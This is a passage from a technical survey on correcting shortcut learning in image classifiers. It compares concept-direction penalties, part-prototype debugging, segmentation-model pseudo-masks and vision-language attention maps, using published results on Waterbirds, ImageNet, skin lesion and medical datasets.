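4. A person inspects the top of the list and corrects the labels.
5. The program refits the direction, and the loop repeats until the labels stop changing.

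They used SVM directions for the ranking because the aim is to detect the artifact. The table shows average precision on unseen test images for four layers of VGG16, an older image network. Average precision takes the share of images ranked at or above each artifact image that contain the artifact, then averages these shares.

| VGG16 layer | Band-aid | Ruler | Timestamp | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
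| 4 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 13 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

Pacemakers in chest X-rays were almost impossible to rank from layer 4 but easy to rank from layer 10, whereas timestamps ranked best from layer 4. A developer should therefore try several layers and inspect a short list from each.

These scores give a rough estimate of the time saved. At layer 10, a random pacemaker image outranked a random image without one 98% of the time. In a dataset of 28,878 X-rays, a typical pacemaker image would therefore have fewer than 600 images without pacemakers above it, compared with about 14,000 in random order. At one second per image, inspecting those would take about 10 minutes instead of four hours. Finding every pacemaker would take longer, because a few rank far down the list.

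The 98% figure can be misleading when the artifact is rare. The figure was also 98% for timestamps at layer 13, but average precision was only 0.43, because even 2% of a large number of clean images can outnumber the images with timestamps. Average precision better indicates how much of the inspection will be wasted.

The estimate is probably optimistic for the first pass, because Pahde and colleagues evaluated the ranking on datasets that already had artifact labels, whereas a developer may start with only a handful of examples. The ranking also exposed mistakes in those labels. Among images labelled as having no ruler or no pacemaker, Pahde and colleagues showed examples from the top 1% of scores that did contain one.

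They also used directions to correct networks with planted artifacts. An uncorrected ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 87% to 28% when every skin photograph had a black circle like a microscope's border, and from 81% to 42% when every chest X-ray was brighter. With the penalty, accuracy on the altered images came close to accuracy on clean ones.

### Marking a learned image part

A user can also mark a concept once by using a network that already divides images into parts. A part-prototype network learns a few typical image parts for each class, such as a wing, and classifies a new image by how closely its parts match. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a tool that lets a user forbid the parts that are shortcuts.

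The tool shows each learned part on the training images that match it best. If the user marks a part as wrong, the tool cuts out the matching region and adds it to a list of forbidden parts, either for one class or for all of them. Further training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\max_{p,\,q}\;\text{match}(p,q)$$

where *K* is the number of classes, *p* is any learned part for class *k*, and *q* is any part forbidden for that class. The loss is high when even one learned part resembles a forbidden one. This also discourages the network from relearning the same shortcut later. The user can mark good parts too, and a similar loss encourages the network to keep them.

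In the first test, Bontempelli and colleagues used five bird species with about 40 training images each. They added coloured squares to the images of three species, using a different colour for each species. Three marks, one per colour, brought the network to the same test performance as a network trained on images without squares. An earlier method that uses masks did not improve with three masks, and did not fully match that performance even with masks on every training image. Drawing about 200 masks at 79 seconds each would take more than four hours.

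This is close to an ideal case for a single mark, because the square for a given species looks the same in every image. Natural backgrounds vary more, and the gains with them were smaller. On five species chosen because their backgrounds misled the network, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62. Most of the improvement came from one species. Each species had only about 20 test images, so a few images could change the result considerably.

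The annotation still took little time. The network had ten learned parts, and the user saw each on five images in each of three rounds. At four seconds per view, that comes to 10 minutes.

ProtoPDebug also raised the F1 score for detecting Covid in chest X-rays from 0.26 to 0.54 on test images from different sources than the training images. Bontempelli and colleagues also changed other training weights between rounds, so the marks may not account for all of the gain. An F1 score of 0.54 is still poor for a diagnostic tool.

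The method's main limitation is that it needs a part-prototype network. A developer with a different type of model would have to train a replacement before giving any feedback, whereas they could fit a concept direction to almost any network.

### Directions entangled with useful features

A direction can contain more than the artifact. Suppose rulers appear only in the two brighter photographs in the two-dimensional example, at (4, 2) and (6, 4). Their mean is then (5, 3), and the difference from the clean mean is (3, 1) instead of (2, 0). The direction includes some lighting, so penalizing it would also discourage the network from using lighting.

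Real datasets have the same problem when an artifact occurs mostly in one class. In the skin photographs that Pahde and colleagues used, band-aids appear only beside one kind of benign mole. Comparing the band-aid images with random images from all classes would mix features of the mole into the band-aid direction, so the comparison images should come from the same class.

In Waterbirds-100, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so the difference between water and land images would include the difference between the birds. The developer would instead need photographs of lakes and forests without birds, which could come from another dataset.

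If the artifact is easy to copy, a person needs to find and cut out only a few good examples. A program can then paste them onto clean images and compare each image with its altered version. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reactive Model Correction* with a green box added to synthetic bird images. Directions from pasted pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the change the box caused, compared with 0.56 for directions from ordinary examples. For light reflections in skin photographs, the figures were 0.62 and 0.47.

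Even an accurate direction can overlap with useful features. Bareeva and colleagues studied a quicker correction that needs no further training. Each time the network makes a prediction, the correction replaces the artifact's component of the activations with the average for clean images. They tested it on a ResNet-18 they had trained to predict the second of two classes whenever the green box appeared. The table shows the results.

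| Correction | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, images with the box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 12.1% |
| On every image | 40.1% | 100.0% |
| Only on images where a detector finds the box | 97.6% | 97.0% |

The network represented the box much like the features of the second class, so removing the box's component also removed evidence for that class, even from images without a box. On real skin photographs with three known artifacts, the same correction lowered clean accuracy from 83.3% to 61.0%. Applying it only where needed restored clean accuracy to 83.0%.

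The detector can miss artifacts, but it may not need more annotation, because the images collected to fit the direction can also serve as its training data. Another option is to penalise the network's sensitivity to the direction during further training, so that it can learn to use other features. In Pahde and colleagues' 2025 experiments with timestamps in images of the digestive tract, removing the component lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy to 83%, while the penalty left it at 97%.

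### Shortcuts with more than one direction

One direction may not cover every form of an artifact. Suppose one kind of ruler adds 2 to the first activation and another adds 2 to the second. With equal numbers of each, the average difference is (1, 1). If a network's output is the first activation minus the second, moving in that direction doesn't change the output, so the penalty is zero, even though either ruler changes the output by 2.

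Something similar may explain why removing the green box's component failed on two other networks. Accuracy on images with the box fell from 27.3% to 0% for VGG16 and from 6.1% to 3.0% for EfficientNet-B0. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing a single direction is not always enough.

Developers can fit a separate direction for each visibly different form of the artifact, or keep fitting new ones until no classifier can detect it. But removing each direction can also remove useful features. When Bareeva and colleagues removed ten different artifacts at once from every image, ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 3.6%. Accuracy stayed at 93.3% when they corrected only images that the network assigned to the affected class and in which a detector found an artifact. A developer who needs several directions should therefore check accuracy on clean images after adding each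 one.

### Artifacts nobody has noticed

Developers must know that an artifact exists before they can collect examples of it, and correcting one artifact can lead the network to rely on another. When a ProtoPDebug user forbade the network from using the branches behind one bird species, it learned to use a chain instead. The user caught this in the next round because the tool showed the newly learned parts, but a developer who penalises one fixed direction isn't shown the new artifact.

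Pahde and colleagues search for unknown artifacts by grouping images according to which parts of the network mattered most for the prediction, then looking for unusual groups. Grouping the heatmaps found the black microscope border, which always appears in the same place, but left images with rulers scattered across groups. Grouping by the importance of features inside the network brought the ruler images together. A person still has to inspect each group, since a rare but medically valid sign can also produce an unusual one.

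A very common artifact may not stand out. When Pahde and colleagues planted noise in half the heart recordings of one class, the affected recordings looked like a normal group instead of an outlier. The noise was visible when they grouped the network's neurons instead of the recordings. Raised brightness in chest X-rays, by contrast, was clear from the groups of images but hard to recognise from the neurons. A thorough search should therefore group both the samples and the neurons, and check the large groups as well as the unusual ones.

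## Using segmentation models as annotators

A segmentation model can outline an object in a fraction of a second, while a person takes about 79 seconds to draw a mask by hand. Researchers call the model's outline a pseudo-mask, and developers can use it in the same losses as a human mask. In several experiments, pseudo-masks improved a network about as much as human masks did. The main risk is that the model outlines the wrong thing, and that risk depends largely on how the developer specifies the target.

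### How a model finds a region

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, introduced TokenCut, which looks for the main object in a photograph without any prompt or label. It works as follows:

1. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a list of numbers. The transformer learned from images alone, without labels.
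2. The program links every pair of patches. A link has strength 1 if the two lists are similar (a cosine similarity of at least 0.2) and almost zero otherwise.
3. It looks for the division into two groups, *A* and *B*, that makes the quantity below as small as possible. It solves an approximate version, which gives each patch a score, and splits the patches at the average score.
4. It treats the group containing the most extreme score as the foreground and keeps the largest connected piece.

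$$\text{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)}+\frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)}$$

*C*(*A*, *B*) is the total strength of the links between the groups, and *C*(*A*, *V*) is the total strength of the links from *A* to all patches.

Suppose an image has two patches of bird and four of water. Each patch has a link of strength 1 to every other patch of its own kind, and one bird patch also has such a link to a water patch it resembles. Separating the bird from the water cuts one link and gives 1/3 + 1/13 = 0.41. Splitting off only the bird patch with no link to water also cuts one link, but gives 1/1 + 1/15 = 1.07. The first value is lower, so minimising the formula keeps the bird whole.

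TokenCut assumes that the image has a foreground object and that background patches have more links than the object's patches. It found an object in 72.1% of images from PASCAL VOC 2012 but only 58.8% of those from COCO, where scenes tend to be more crowded. It also doesn't select for the object that matters, so in a photograph of an angler holding a fish, it may outline the angler.

Segment Anything lets a person choose an object to segment by clicking on it or drawing a box around it. Grounded-SAM takes a written phrase instead. It uses Grounding DINO to draw boxes around whatever the phrase describes and Segment Anything to turn those boxes into masks.

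*SAM 3* does both jobs in one model and outlines every instance of a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus". As *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) explains, the result depends more on how well the model connects words to images than on where someone clicks. SAM 3 estimates the probability that the concept appears anywhere in the image and multiplies each candidate region's score by it. If the probability is 0.1, a region that scores 0.9 ends up with 0.09. This is useful for shortcuts such as rulers, which appear in only some images.

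The table estimates the time to obtain masks for 1,500 images, using the annotation times given earlier and the published speeds of the models.

| Method | What a person supplies | Time for 1,500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing by hand | Every outline | 33 hours of work |
| Segment Anything | A box on each object | 2.9 hours of work |
| Segment Anything | A click on each object | 1 hour of work |
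| TokenCut | Nothing | 8 minutes of computing |
| SAM 3 | One phrase per class | 45 seconds of computing |

Checking every pseudo-mask at four seconds each would add 100 minutes. For a small job, such as drawing boxes around 48 birds, pseudo-masks save almost no time. They are more useful when a developer wants to mark every image, or already has boxes and wants to use a loss that needs exact outlines.

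### Three images per class

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, compared human masks with masks from TokenCut. They wanted to correct large networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These networks often relied on the background. One classified a lemon on grass as a golf ball, and another classified a bus in snow as a snowplow.

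Their method, RobustViT, uses three images from each of 500 classes, or 1,500 in total. Its explanation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}=2\,\text{MSE}\big(R\odot(1-S),\,0\big)+0.3\,\text{MSE}\big(R\odot S,\,1\big)$$

where *R* is the attribution map, *S* is the mask and MSE is the mean squared error. The first term penalises attribution on the background and the second rewards attribution on the object. The reward has a lower weight because a network doesn't need to use every part of an object.

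A classification term raises the network's confidence in the class it already predicts. Without this term, the maps came to resemble the masks, but accuracy collapsed.

The table shows accuracy for ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, and the average change over seven networks. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard networks tend to misclassify, so accuracy on it starts low. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects against varied backgrounds and from varied angles.

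| Test images | ViT-B before | ViT-B, human masks | ViT-B, TokenCut masks | Average change, human | Average change, TokenCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 81.5% | 80.3% | 80.4% | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.0% | 24.1% | 23.0% | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 42.2% | 40.8% | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4% | 36.2% | 35.8% | +0.9 | +1.1 |

On ImageNet-A, ViT-B did slightly better with human masks, but TokenCut masks did at least as well on five of the seven networks. The choice of loss mattered more than the source of the masks. When Chefer and colleagues used the same human masks with the older penalty on input gradients, ViT-B reached only 18.9%, although they found that penalty hard to tune.

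In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) later reran RobustViT on synthetic images that vary an object's position, rotation and size. Human masks beat TokenCut masks in all nine comparisons, but by at most 1.5 points. For ImageNet photographs, which usually show one main object, that is a small loss in exchange for avoiding 33 hours of drawing.

### Masks of named parts

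A mask of the whole object treats every part of it as equally useful. Elisha and colleagues argue that a network should instead learn to use distinctive parts, such as a bird's beak and wings. Their method obtains masks of these parts as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak".
2. Grounded-SAM looks for each concept in 30 images of the class.
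3. The program drops concepts that appear in too few of these images (15% or fewer). It also checks that the concepts overlap sufficiently with a mask of the class. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes, or about four each.
4. Grounded-SAM outlines the remaining concepts in 1,500 training images, and the program merges the outlines for each image into one mask.
5. Further training moves attribution into the mask, with the same classification term as RobustViT.

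The explanation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}=-\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log R_p-\frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-R_p)$$

Here $R_p$ is the attribution at pixel *p* and lies between 0 and 1. *S* is the set of pixels inside the mask, and $\bar S$ is the set outside it. Before weighting and averaging, an outside pixel with an attribution of 0.9 contributes 2.3 to the loss, while one with 0.1 contributes about 0.1.

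When Elisha and colleagues compared mask types, ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.09% to 24.12% with human masks of the whole object and to 26.05% with concept masks. They also used Grounded-SAM to outline whole objects from the class name. They describe the results as nearly identical to those with human masks, but give no figures.

The masks don't need to cover every class. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 points for classes that had masks and by 8.0 points for classes that had none.

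#### Whether concept masks beat object masks

Elisha and colleagues conclude that concept masks provide better guidance than object masks. The evidence for this is weak on ImageNet-A, because their result for ViT-B with concept masks varies between experiments by more than the gap between mask types.

| Experiment | Accuracy with concept masks |
|---|---|
| Main comparison with other methods | 27.76% |
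| Concept masks against object masks | 26.05% |
| Removing parts of the loss | 24.11% |
| Comparing kinds of attribution map | 27.82% |

The range is 3.7 points, while concept masks beat object masks by only 1.9 points. Random variation doesn't explain the range, since the main result had a standard deviation of 0.14 over five runs. The main comparison apparently started from a different baseline, as its uncorrected ViT-B scored 80.41% on ordinary ImageNet images instead of 81.53%.

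However, the experiments on mask types and on the loss had different results for concept masks on ImageNet-A, with 26.05% accuracy in one and 24.11% in the other. The lower figure is no better than the 24.12% for human object masks. Both experiments started from the same accuracy on ImageNet-A, and their results were identical on four of nine test sets. The advantage of concept masks is more consistent on ordinary ImageNet images, where accuracy was 82.57% in both experiments, compared with 80.25% for object masks.

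The experiment on the loss also suggests why the type of mask may matter little. Removing the term that rewards attribution on concepts left accuracy on ImageNet-A almost unchanged at 24.10%, while removing the penalty on attribution elsewhere lowered it to 19.14%. Rao and colleagues' box experiments likewise suggested that penalising attribution to the wrong region matters most. A mask of the whole object is enough for that penalty, so a developer can start by prompting the segmentation model with just the class name.

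Concept masks can also mark the shortcut as something the model should use. Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow concepts outside the object, such as "branch" for a lorikeet and "water" for a duck, but on Waterbirds, "water" is the shortcut. Someone should therefore check the list of concepts before training. At ten seconds per concept, checking four concepts for each of two classes would take about 80 seconds.

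#### Whether the method needs human masks

Elisha and colleagues present their method as free of manual annotation, but the overlap check in step 3 needs a mask of the class in each image, and they don't say where these masks came from. The human masks that Chefer and colleagues used cover only ten training images per class, and this step uses 30. The masks may have come from Grounded-SAM, prompted with the class name.

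The source made no difference in practice, because every concept that appeared often enough also passed the overlap check. A developer could therefore skip the check.

It is less clear whether filtering helps. Accuracy on ImageNet-A was 26.01% with no filtering, 25.13% with loose thresholds, 27.92% with the standard ones and 24.59% with strict ones. Elisha and colleagues attribute the poor result with loose thresholds to noisy concepts, but accuracy was higher with no filtering, which should have let in more noise. The standard thresholds also gave the best accuracy on one of the test sets, and that accuracy may be optimistic if it influenced the choice of thresholds.

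### When pseudo-masks made accuracy worse

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Attribution to Action* that masks from Segment Anything can harm a classifier. Their method, ALIGN, trains a small second network, the masker, to produce masks suited to the task. The classifier first trains on labels alone for 200 steps, then the two networks take turns training.

The masker tries to keep the parts of the image that the classifier needs. For an image *x* with correct class *y* and a soft mask *M*, its main loss is

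$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=\big(f_y(x\odot M)-f_y(x\odot(1-M))-1\big)^2$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class. If that probability is 0.9 for the masked region alone and 0.2 for the rest of the image, the loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier then trains to predict the labels and to make its Grad-CAM map match the mask.

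Hong and colleagues tested different masks on four photo collections that share five classes. The table shows accuracy on held-out images from the same collection.

| Mask | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
| Segment Anything | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
| Brightness of each pixel | 86.90% | 78.79% | 99.86% | 80.13% |
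| Learned by the masker | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

They write that training with Segment Anything masks worked better than training without masks, but accuracy was lower with the masks on all four collections. Segment Anything also did worse than a mask that marks bright pixels. On VOC2007 the brightness mask did as well as the learned one, so the gain there is poor evidence that the learned masks found the right objects.

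#### What could reconcile the results

The prompt is the simplest explanation for the difference from the ImageNet results. Elisha and colleagues gave Grounded-SAM a phrase connected with the class. Hong and colleagues don't say how they prompted Segment Anything or chose among its masks, and the model can't determine on its own which object the classifier is supposed to recognise. In one of their examples, a photograph of dogs, the mask mostly covers the surroundings, so training on it would push the classifier towards relying on the background.

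Not all the masks were this bad. When Hong and colleagues asked volunteers to compare the two kinds of mask, the volunteers preferred the learned mask 149 times and Segment Anything's 115 times.

The test images also differ, because those in the table come from the same collection as the training images, so ignoring the background may reduce accuracy. RobustViT also lost accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, even with human masks. Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN across collections, where it beat ordinary training in 8 of 12 pairings, but they didn't report the same test for Segment Anything masks.

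The training method may also have contributed. ALIGN compares the whole map with the mask pixel by pixel, so a fragmented mask gives the classifier a fragmented target. RobustViT gives more weight to penalizing attribution on the background, so gaps in the object mask matter less. Neither paper includes a direct test, which would use the same network and loss with both text-prompted and unprompted masks and compare accuracy on images without the shortcut.

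#### Why learned masks can preserve a shortcut

Hong and colleagues also tested already-trained networks on images with everything outside the mask blurred. On VOC2007, an ordinary network scored 80.00% with Segment Anything masks and 85.92% with learned masks. The higher score shows that the learned masks kept more of what the network used, but they may not have kept the right object.

A masker trained this way can include a shortcut in its mask. If the classifier has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water, a mask that keeps the water gets a low loss. On Waterbirds-100, nothing in the training labels would correct this. A text prompt such as "bird" supplies the missing information by naming the part of the image the developer means.

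### How much accuracy exact masks add

Hundal and colleagues tested CAMAL, the loss that compares average attribution inside and outside a mask, on six types of network and three datasets (breast ultrasound scans, pet photographs, and flower photographs). They repeated each experiment with ten splits of the data.

The experiment used masks that came with the datasets, and the paper mentions SAM 3 only as a cheaper source. The results therefore show how much good masks help, but not whether SAM 3 can produce them. The comparison networks were trained with rough regions from the attention maps of CLIP, a vision-language model. The table averages the results over the six networks. Overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) between the attribution map and the dataset's mask.

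| Dataset | Overlap, dataset masks | Overlap, CLIP regions | Accuracy, dataset masks | Accuracy, CLIP regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 37.5% | 2.5% | 85.4% | 83.6% |
| Pets | 72.9% | 4.0% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| Flowers | 72.9% | 9.8% | 94.9% | 94.7% |

The better masks greatly improved the maps but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average. Almost all of that gain came from ResNet and ConvNeXt, which improved by an average of 3.6 points. The other four networks did about equally well with either kind of region.

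In a separate set of runs, CAMAL beat training without guidance in 16 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, with an average gain of 3.1 points. It increased training time by 0.2% to 73%, depending on the combination.

These results give developers who mainly want accuracy a reason to try cheap masks before paying for exact ones. They don't establish how precise the masks must be to correct a shortcut, since none of the datasets had a planted one. RobustViT, Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning and ALIGN also don't report worst-group accuracy, which is a related gap.

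### Shortcuts that an object mask misses

An object mask trains the network to ignore the background, but it can't correct a shortcut inside the object, such as the clothes in Satriani and colleagues' photographs of men and women.

RobustViT's results on sketches may reflect the same limit. Accuracy on them rose by only about one point, which Chefer and colleagues attribute to sketches usually having little or no background. The small gain also implies that the guidance did little about other difficulties, such as the missing colour and texture.

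A text-prompted model can sometimes outline the shortcut instead of the object. A developer could prompt SAM 3 with "skirt" or "ruler" and penalise attribution inside the resulting masks. One phrase covers the whole dataset, much as a concept direction does. But the developer has to know what the shortcut is, whereas prompting for the object requires only the class name.

The phrase also has to be unambiguous. *SAM 3* gives the examples of "mouse", which has two meanings, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. If a mask extends from the shortcut onto the object, retraining could penalise useful features, so it is worth checking the mask's boundaries as well as whether the model found the right thing.

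The effect of a missing mask depends on whether the developer asked the segmentation model to mark an irrelevant feature or the object itself. If the model misses an irrelevant feature, such as a ruler, that image adds no penalty. If it misses the object, the whole image counts as background, and the loss discourages the network from using anything in it. Developers should therefore exclude images with empty object masks from the explanation loss. Elisha and colleagues report that Grounded-SAM misses parts more often when they cover less than 2% of the image, such as the beak of a distant bird.

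Automatic checks are better at finding inaccurate masks than missing ones. To build SAM 3's training data, its developers trained language models to judge whether each mask was accurate and whether the masks covered every instance. On new kinds of images, the accuracy check worked without further training, but the check for missing instances needed some human examples.

Concept directions or counterfactual images are still better for shortcuts with no outline, such as a follicle's size or an image's brightness. A language model may also generate a concept that isn't visible as a region. Elisha and colleagues give the example of a lion's "aggressive behaviour", which Grounded-SAM can't locate.

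### Specialised images

Segmentation models learn mostly from everyday images, so they may not recognise specialist terms. In *Toward Mask Annotation-Free Surgical Instrument Segmentation from Endoscopic Images*, Poudel, Simon and Linte (2026) tested this by comparing SAM 3's masks of surgical instruments with human masks, using frames from two collections of robot-assisted surgery videos. The table shows the average IoU.

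| Method | EndoVis 2017 | EndoVis 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3, prompted with instrument names | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| SAM 3, prompted with "tool" | 74.1% | 79.8% |
| U-Net, trained on human masks | 75.4% | – |

Prompting SAM 3 with the generic word "tool" worked far better than using the correct instrument names, even though Poudel and colleagues used the human labels to prompt only for instruments that were present. With "tool", SAM 3 performed nearly as well as U-Net, a standard segmentation network trained on human masks of surgical instruments. A surgeon who tried only "monopolar curved scissors" could easily conclude that SAM 3 was useless for these images.

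Some of SAM 3's masks were much worse than its average. On EndoVis 2017, the standard deviation was 31 percentage points for SAM 3, compared with 18 for U-Net. SAM 3 also sometimes outlined tissue as if it were an instrument.

The word "tool" doesn't distinguish one instrument from another, so Poudel and colleagues trained a vision-language model to name each outlined region and reject regions that contained no tool. The resulting average IoU per instrument type was only 21.8% on EndoVis 2017 and 30.0% on EndoVis 2018. With perfect naming, the same masks would have scored 42.3% and 59.5%. These masks could help a network distinguish instruments from tissue, but they are much less suitable if the shortcut is one particular instrument.

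A language model may suggest imprecise concepts in a specialised field, so Elisha and colleagues recommend a specialist model or an expert's list of concepts. Before running a segmentation model on the whole dataset, the developer should try several prompts, both technical and generic, on the same sample. Checking 100 masks at four seconds each takes under seven minutes, and drawing 20 by hand for comparison takes about 26 minutes if the outlines are no harder to trace than those in ordinary photographs.

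## Using vision-language and language models as annotators

A segmentation model can outline whatever the developer names, but someone still has to decide what to name. Vision-language models and language models could take over more of this work by locating things in an image from a description and judging whether a feature is a legitimate basis for a prediction. Vision-language models have located common objects well enough to correct a classifier. The evidence that language models can judge features is weaker, because in the main experiment the model applied a rule that a person had already written.

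### From a sentence to an attention map

Petryk and colleagues introduced a method called GALS, which corrects a classifier without any hand-drawn masks. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a sentence into a vector, and its training pulled the vectors of matching pairs together. On Waterbirds, GALS works as follows:

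1. The developer writes two sentences, "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird".
2. For each training image, a program measures how similar the image's vector is to each sentence's vector.
3. Grad-CAM shows which parts of the image raised that similarity, on a grid of 7 by 7 cells.
4. The program averages the maps for the two sentences, scales the values to between 0 and 1, and enlarges the map to fit the image. Each cell then covers 32 by 32 pixels.
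5. The classifier trains on the labels, with a penalty for sensitivity to pixels where the map is low.

The explanation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial \hat{y}_i}{\partial x_i}\,(1-A_i)\right|$$

where $A_i$ is the map for image *i*, *m* is the number of images in the batch, and the bars denote absolute values combined over all pixels. A pixel with a gradient of 2 contributes 0.2 if the map gives it 0.9, and 1.8 if the map gives it 0.1. The map can therefore express doubt, which an ordinary mask cannot. CLIP's work ends before training starts, so the finished classifier runs without it.

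The table shows test accuracy averaged over ten runs, with the four groups weighted equally in the "all groups" columns. The attention branch network learns its own attention map without using language.

| Method | Waterbirds, all groups | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds-100, all groups | Waterbirds-100, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone, no further training | 73.2% | 43.5% | 73.2% | 43.5% |
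| Simple classifier on CLIP's features | 80.6% | 56.9% | 68.4% | 32.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 86.9% | 73.1% | 69.8% | 34.3% |
| Attention branch network | 86.0% | 65.0% | 72.2% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-50 with GALS | 89.1% | 76.5% | 79.7% | 56.7% |

CLIP was much more useful for finding birds than for classifying them. "Waterbird" and "landbird" are rare terms on the web, but "bird" is common. A developer can therefore use CLIP to help with a classification task it does badly, as long as the sentence given to CLIP describes something it can locate.

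On Waterbirds-100, Petryk and colleagues' GALS raised worst-group accuracy by 22 points and required writing only two sentences. That is at least as good as the 16-point gain that Rao and colleagues got from 48 bounding boxes, although the baselines differed and Petryk and colleagues had tuned their settings on balanced images.

Changing the sentences adapts the method to a different task. For the task of naming the background in Waterbirds-100, sentences describing a "nature scene", an "outdoor scene" and a "landscape" raised worst-group accuracy from 72.9% to 80.2%.

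GALS also helped on photographs without a planted shortcut. Guidance with the word "meat" raised accuracy on five kinds of red meat from 67.4% to 71.2%. On COCO photographs labelled by apparent gender, guidance with the word "person" raised accuracy on women from 66.8% to 74.2% but lowered it on men from 83.6% to 79.8%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports larger gains from a different form of language guidance on face photographs where hair colour was the shortcut. Accuracy rose by 22% for blond men and 70% for non-blond women, two groups missing from the training data.

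Errors in CLIP's maps can carry over to the classifier they guide. Petryk and colleagues show photographs in which CLIP's map missed the bird or the meat, and the classifier trained on such maps missed it too. On Waterbirds-100, guidance raised the share of test images in which the classifier's explanation peaked on the bird from 46.5% to only 59.3%. CLIP also handles descriptions that relate several things poorly, such as a person in a blue shirt sitting next to a table.

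### Prompts that name the shortcut

Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, replaced CLIP's maps with maps from WeCLIP+, a newer vision-language model for segmentation. They scale the classifier's map *S* and the WeCLIP+ map *M* so that each adds up to 1, then minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}=\sum_{p}S_p\log\frac{S_p}{M_p}$$

The sum runs over all pixels *p*. The loss is large when the classifier's map is bright where the WeCLIP+ map is nearly dark. The network trains on this loss alone for the first 11 to 13 of its 30 passes over the data, then starts learning the labels.

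Yang and colleagues tested the method on DecoyMNIST, the digits with a telltale patch, and on ColoredMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in training and the test set reverses the colours. The methods in the middle columns use human annotation.

| Test accuracy | No guidance | Penalty on input gradients | Concept distillation | WeCLIP+ maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.9% | 64.9% |
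| DecoyMNIST | 52.8% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

Yang and colleagues describe the method as free of annotation. It requires no drawing, but someone has to know what the shortcut is. WeCLIP+ takes a list of background words as well as the word "digit", and for DecoyMNIST this list included "corner", "patch", "box" and "corner patch". They explain that these words help WeCLIP+ separate the patch from the digit, but don't report how well the method works without the words.

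In ColoredMNIST, a mask of the digit cannot separate its shape from its colour, so Yang and colleagues reduced each mask to a thin band along the digit's edge. This makes sense only if the developer already knows that colour is the shortcut. GALS requires less prior knowledge because its prompt, "a photo of a bird", describes the task without mentioning the background.

### Turning a few judgements into labels for every image

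By writing "bird", the developer has already decided what the classifier should use. Enouen and Galhotra tested whether a language model can make that decision. Their method for correcting concept bottleneck models, CBDebug, works as follows:

1. A reviewer looks through the model's concepts and marks the spurious ones, such as "beach" or "forest".
2. The program removes these concepts from the model but keeps its scores for them on every training image. A few marks thus become approximate background labels for all 4,795 Waterbirds images.
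3. The program reweights the images so that the rejected concepts no longer predict the class.
4. It blends pictures of rejected concepts into some of the images, mostly those with low weights. With text concepts, an altered image keeps three quarters of the original and its original label.
5. The program retrains the model on the altered and reweighted images.

To find the weights, the program makes a copy of the concept scores and class labels, and shuffles the labels in the copy. This breaks any link between concept and class. A small classifier then learns to tell the shuffled copy from the original. If *η* is its estimated probability that an example came from the shuffled copy, the weight is

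$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A waterbird with a high score for "forest" is rare in the original and more common in the shuffled copy. If *η* is 0.8 for such an image, its weight is 4. A waterbird with a high score for "lake" might have an *η* of 0.3, which gives a weight of 0.43.

The table shows the average weights from one reviewer's marks. The last column shows the weights the same formula would produce with perfect labels for land and water, calculated from the group sizes.

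| Group | Images | Average weight from concept scores | Weight with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The concept scores shift the weights in the right direction, but only part of the way. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of waterbird images. With the concept scores, they receive 39% of the total weight on waterbirds, compared with 74% with perfect labels. Some of the link between background and class therefore remains.

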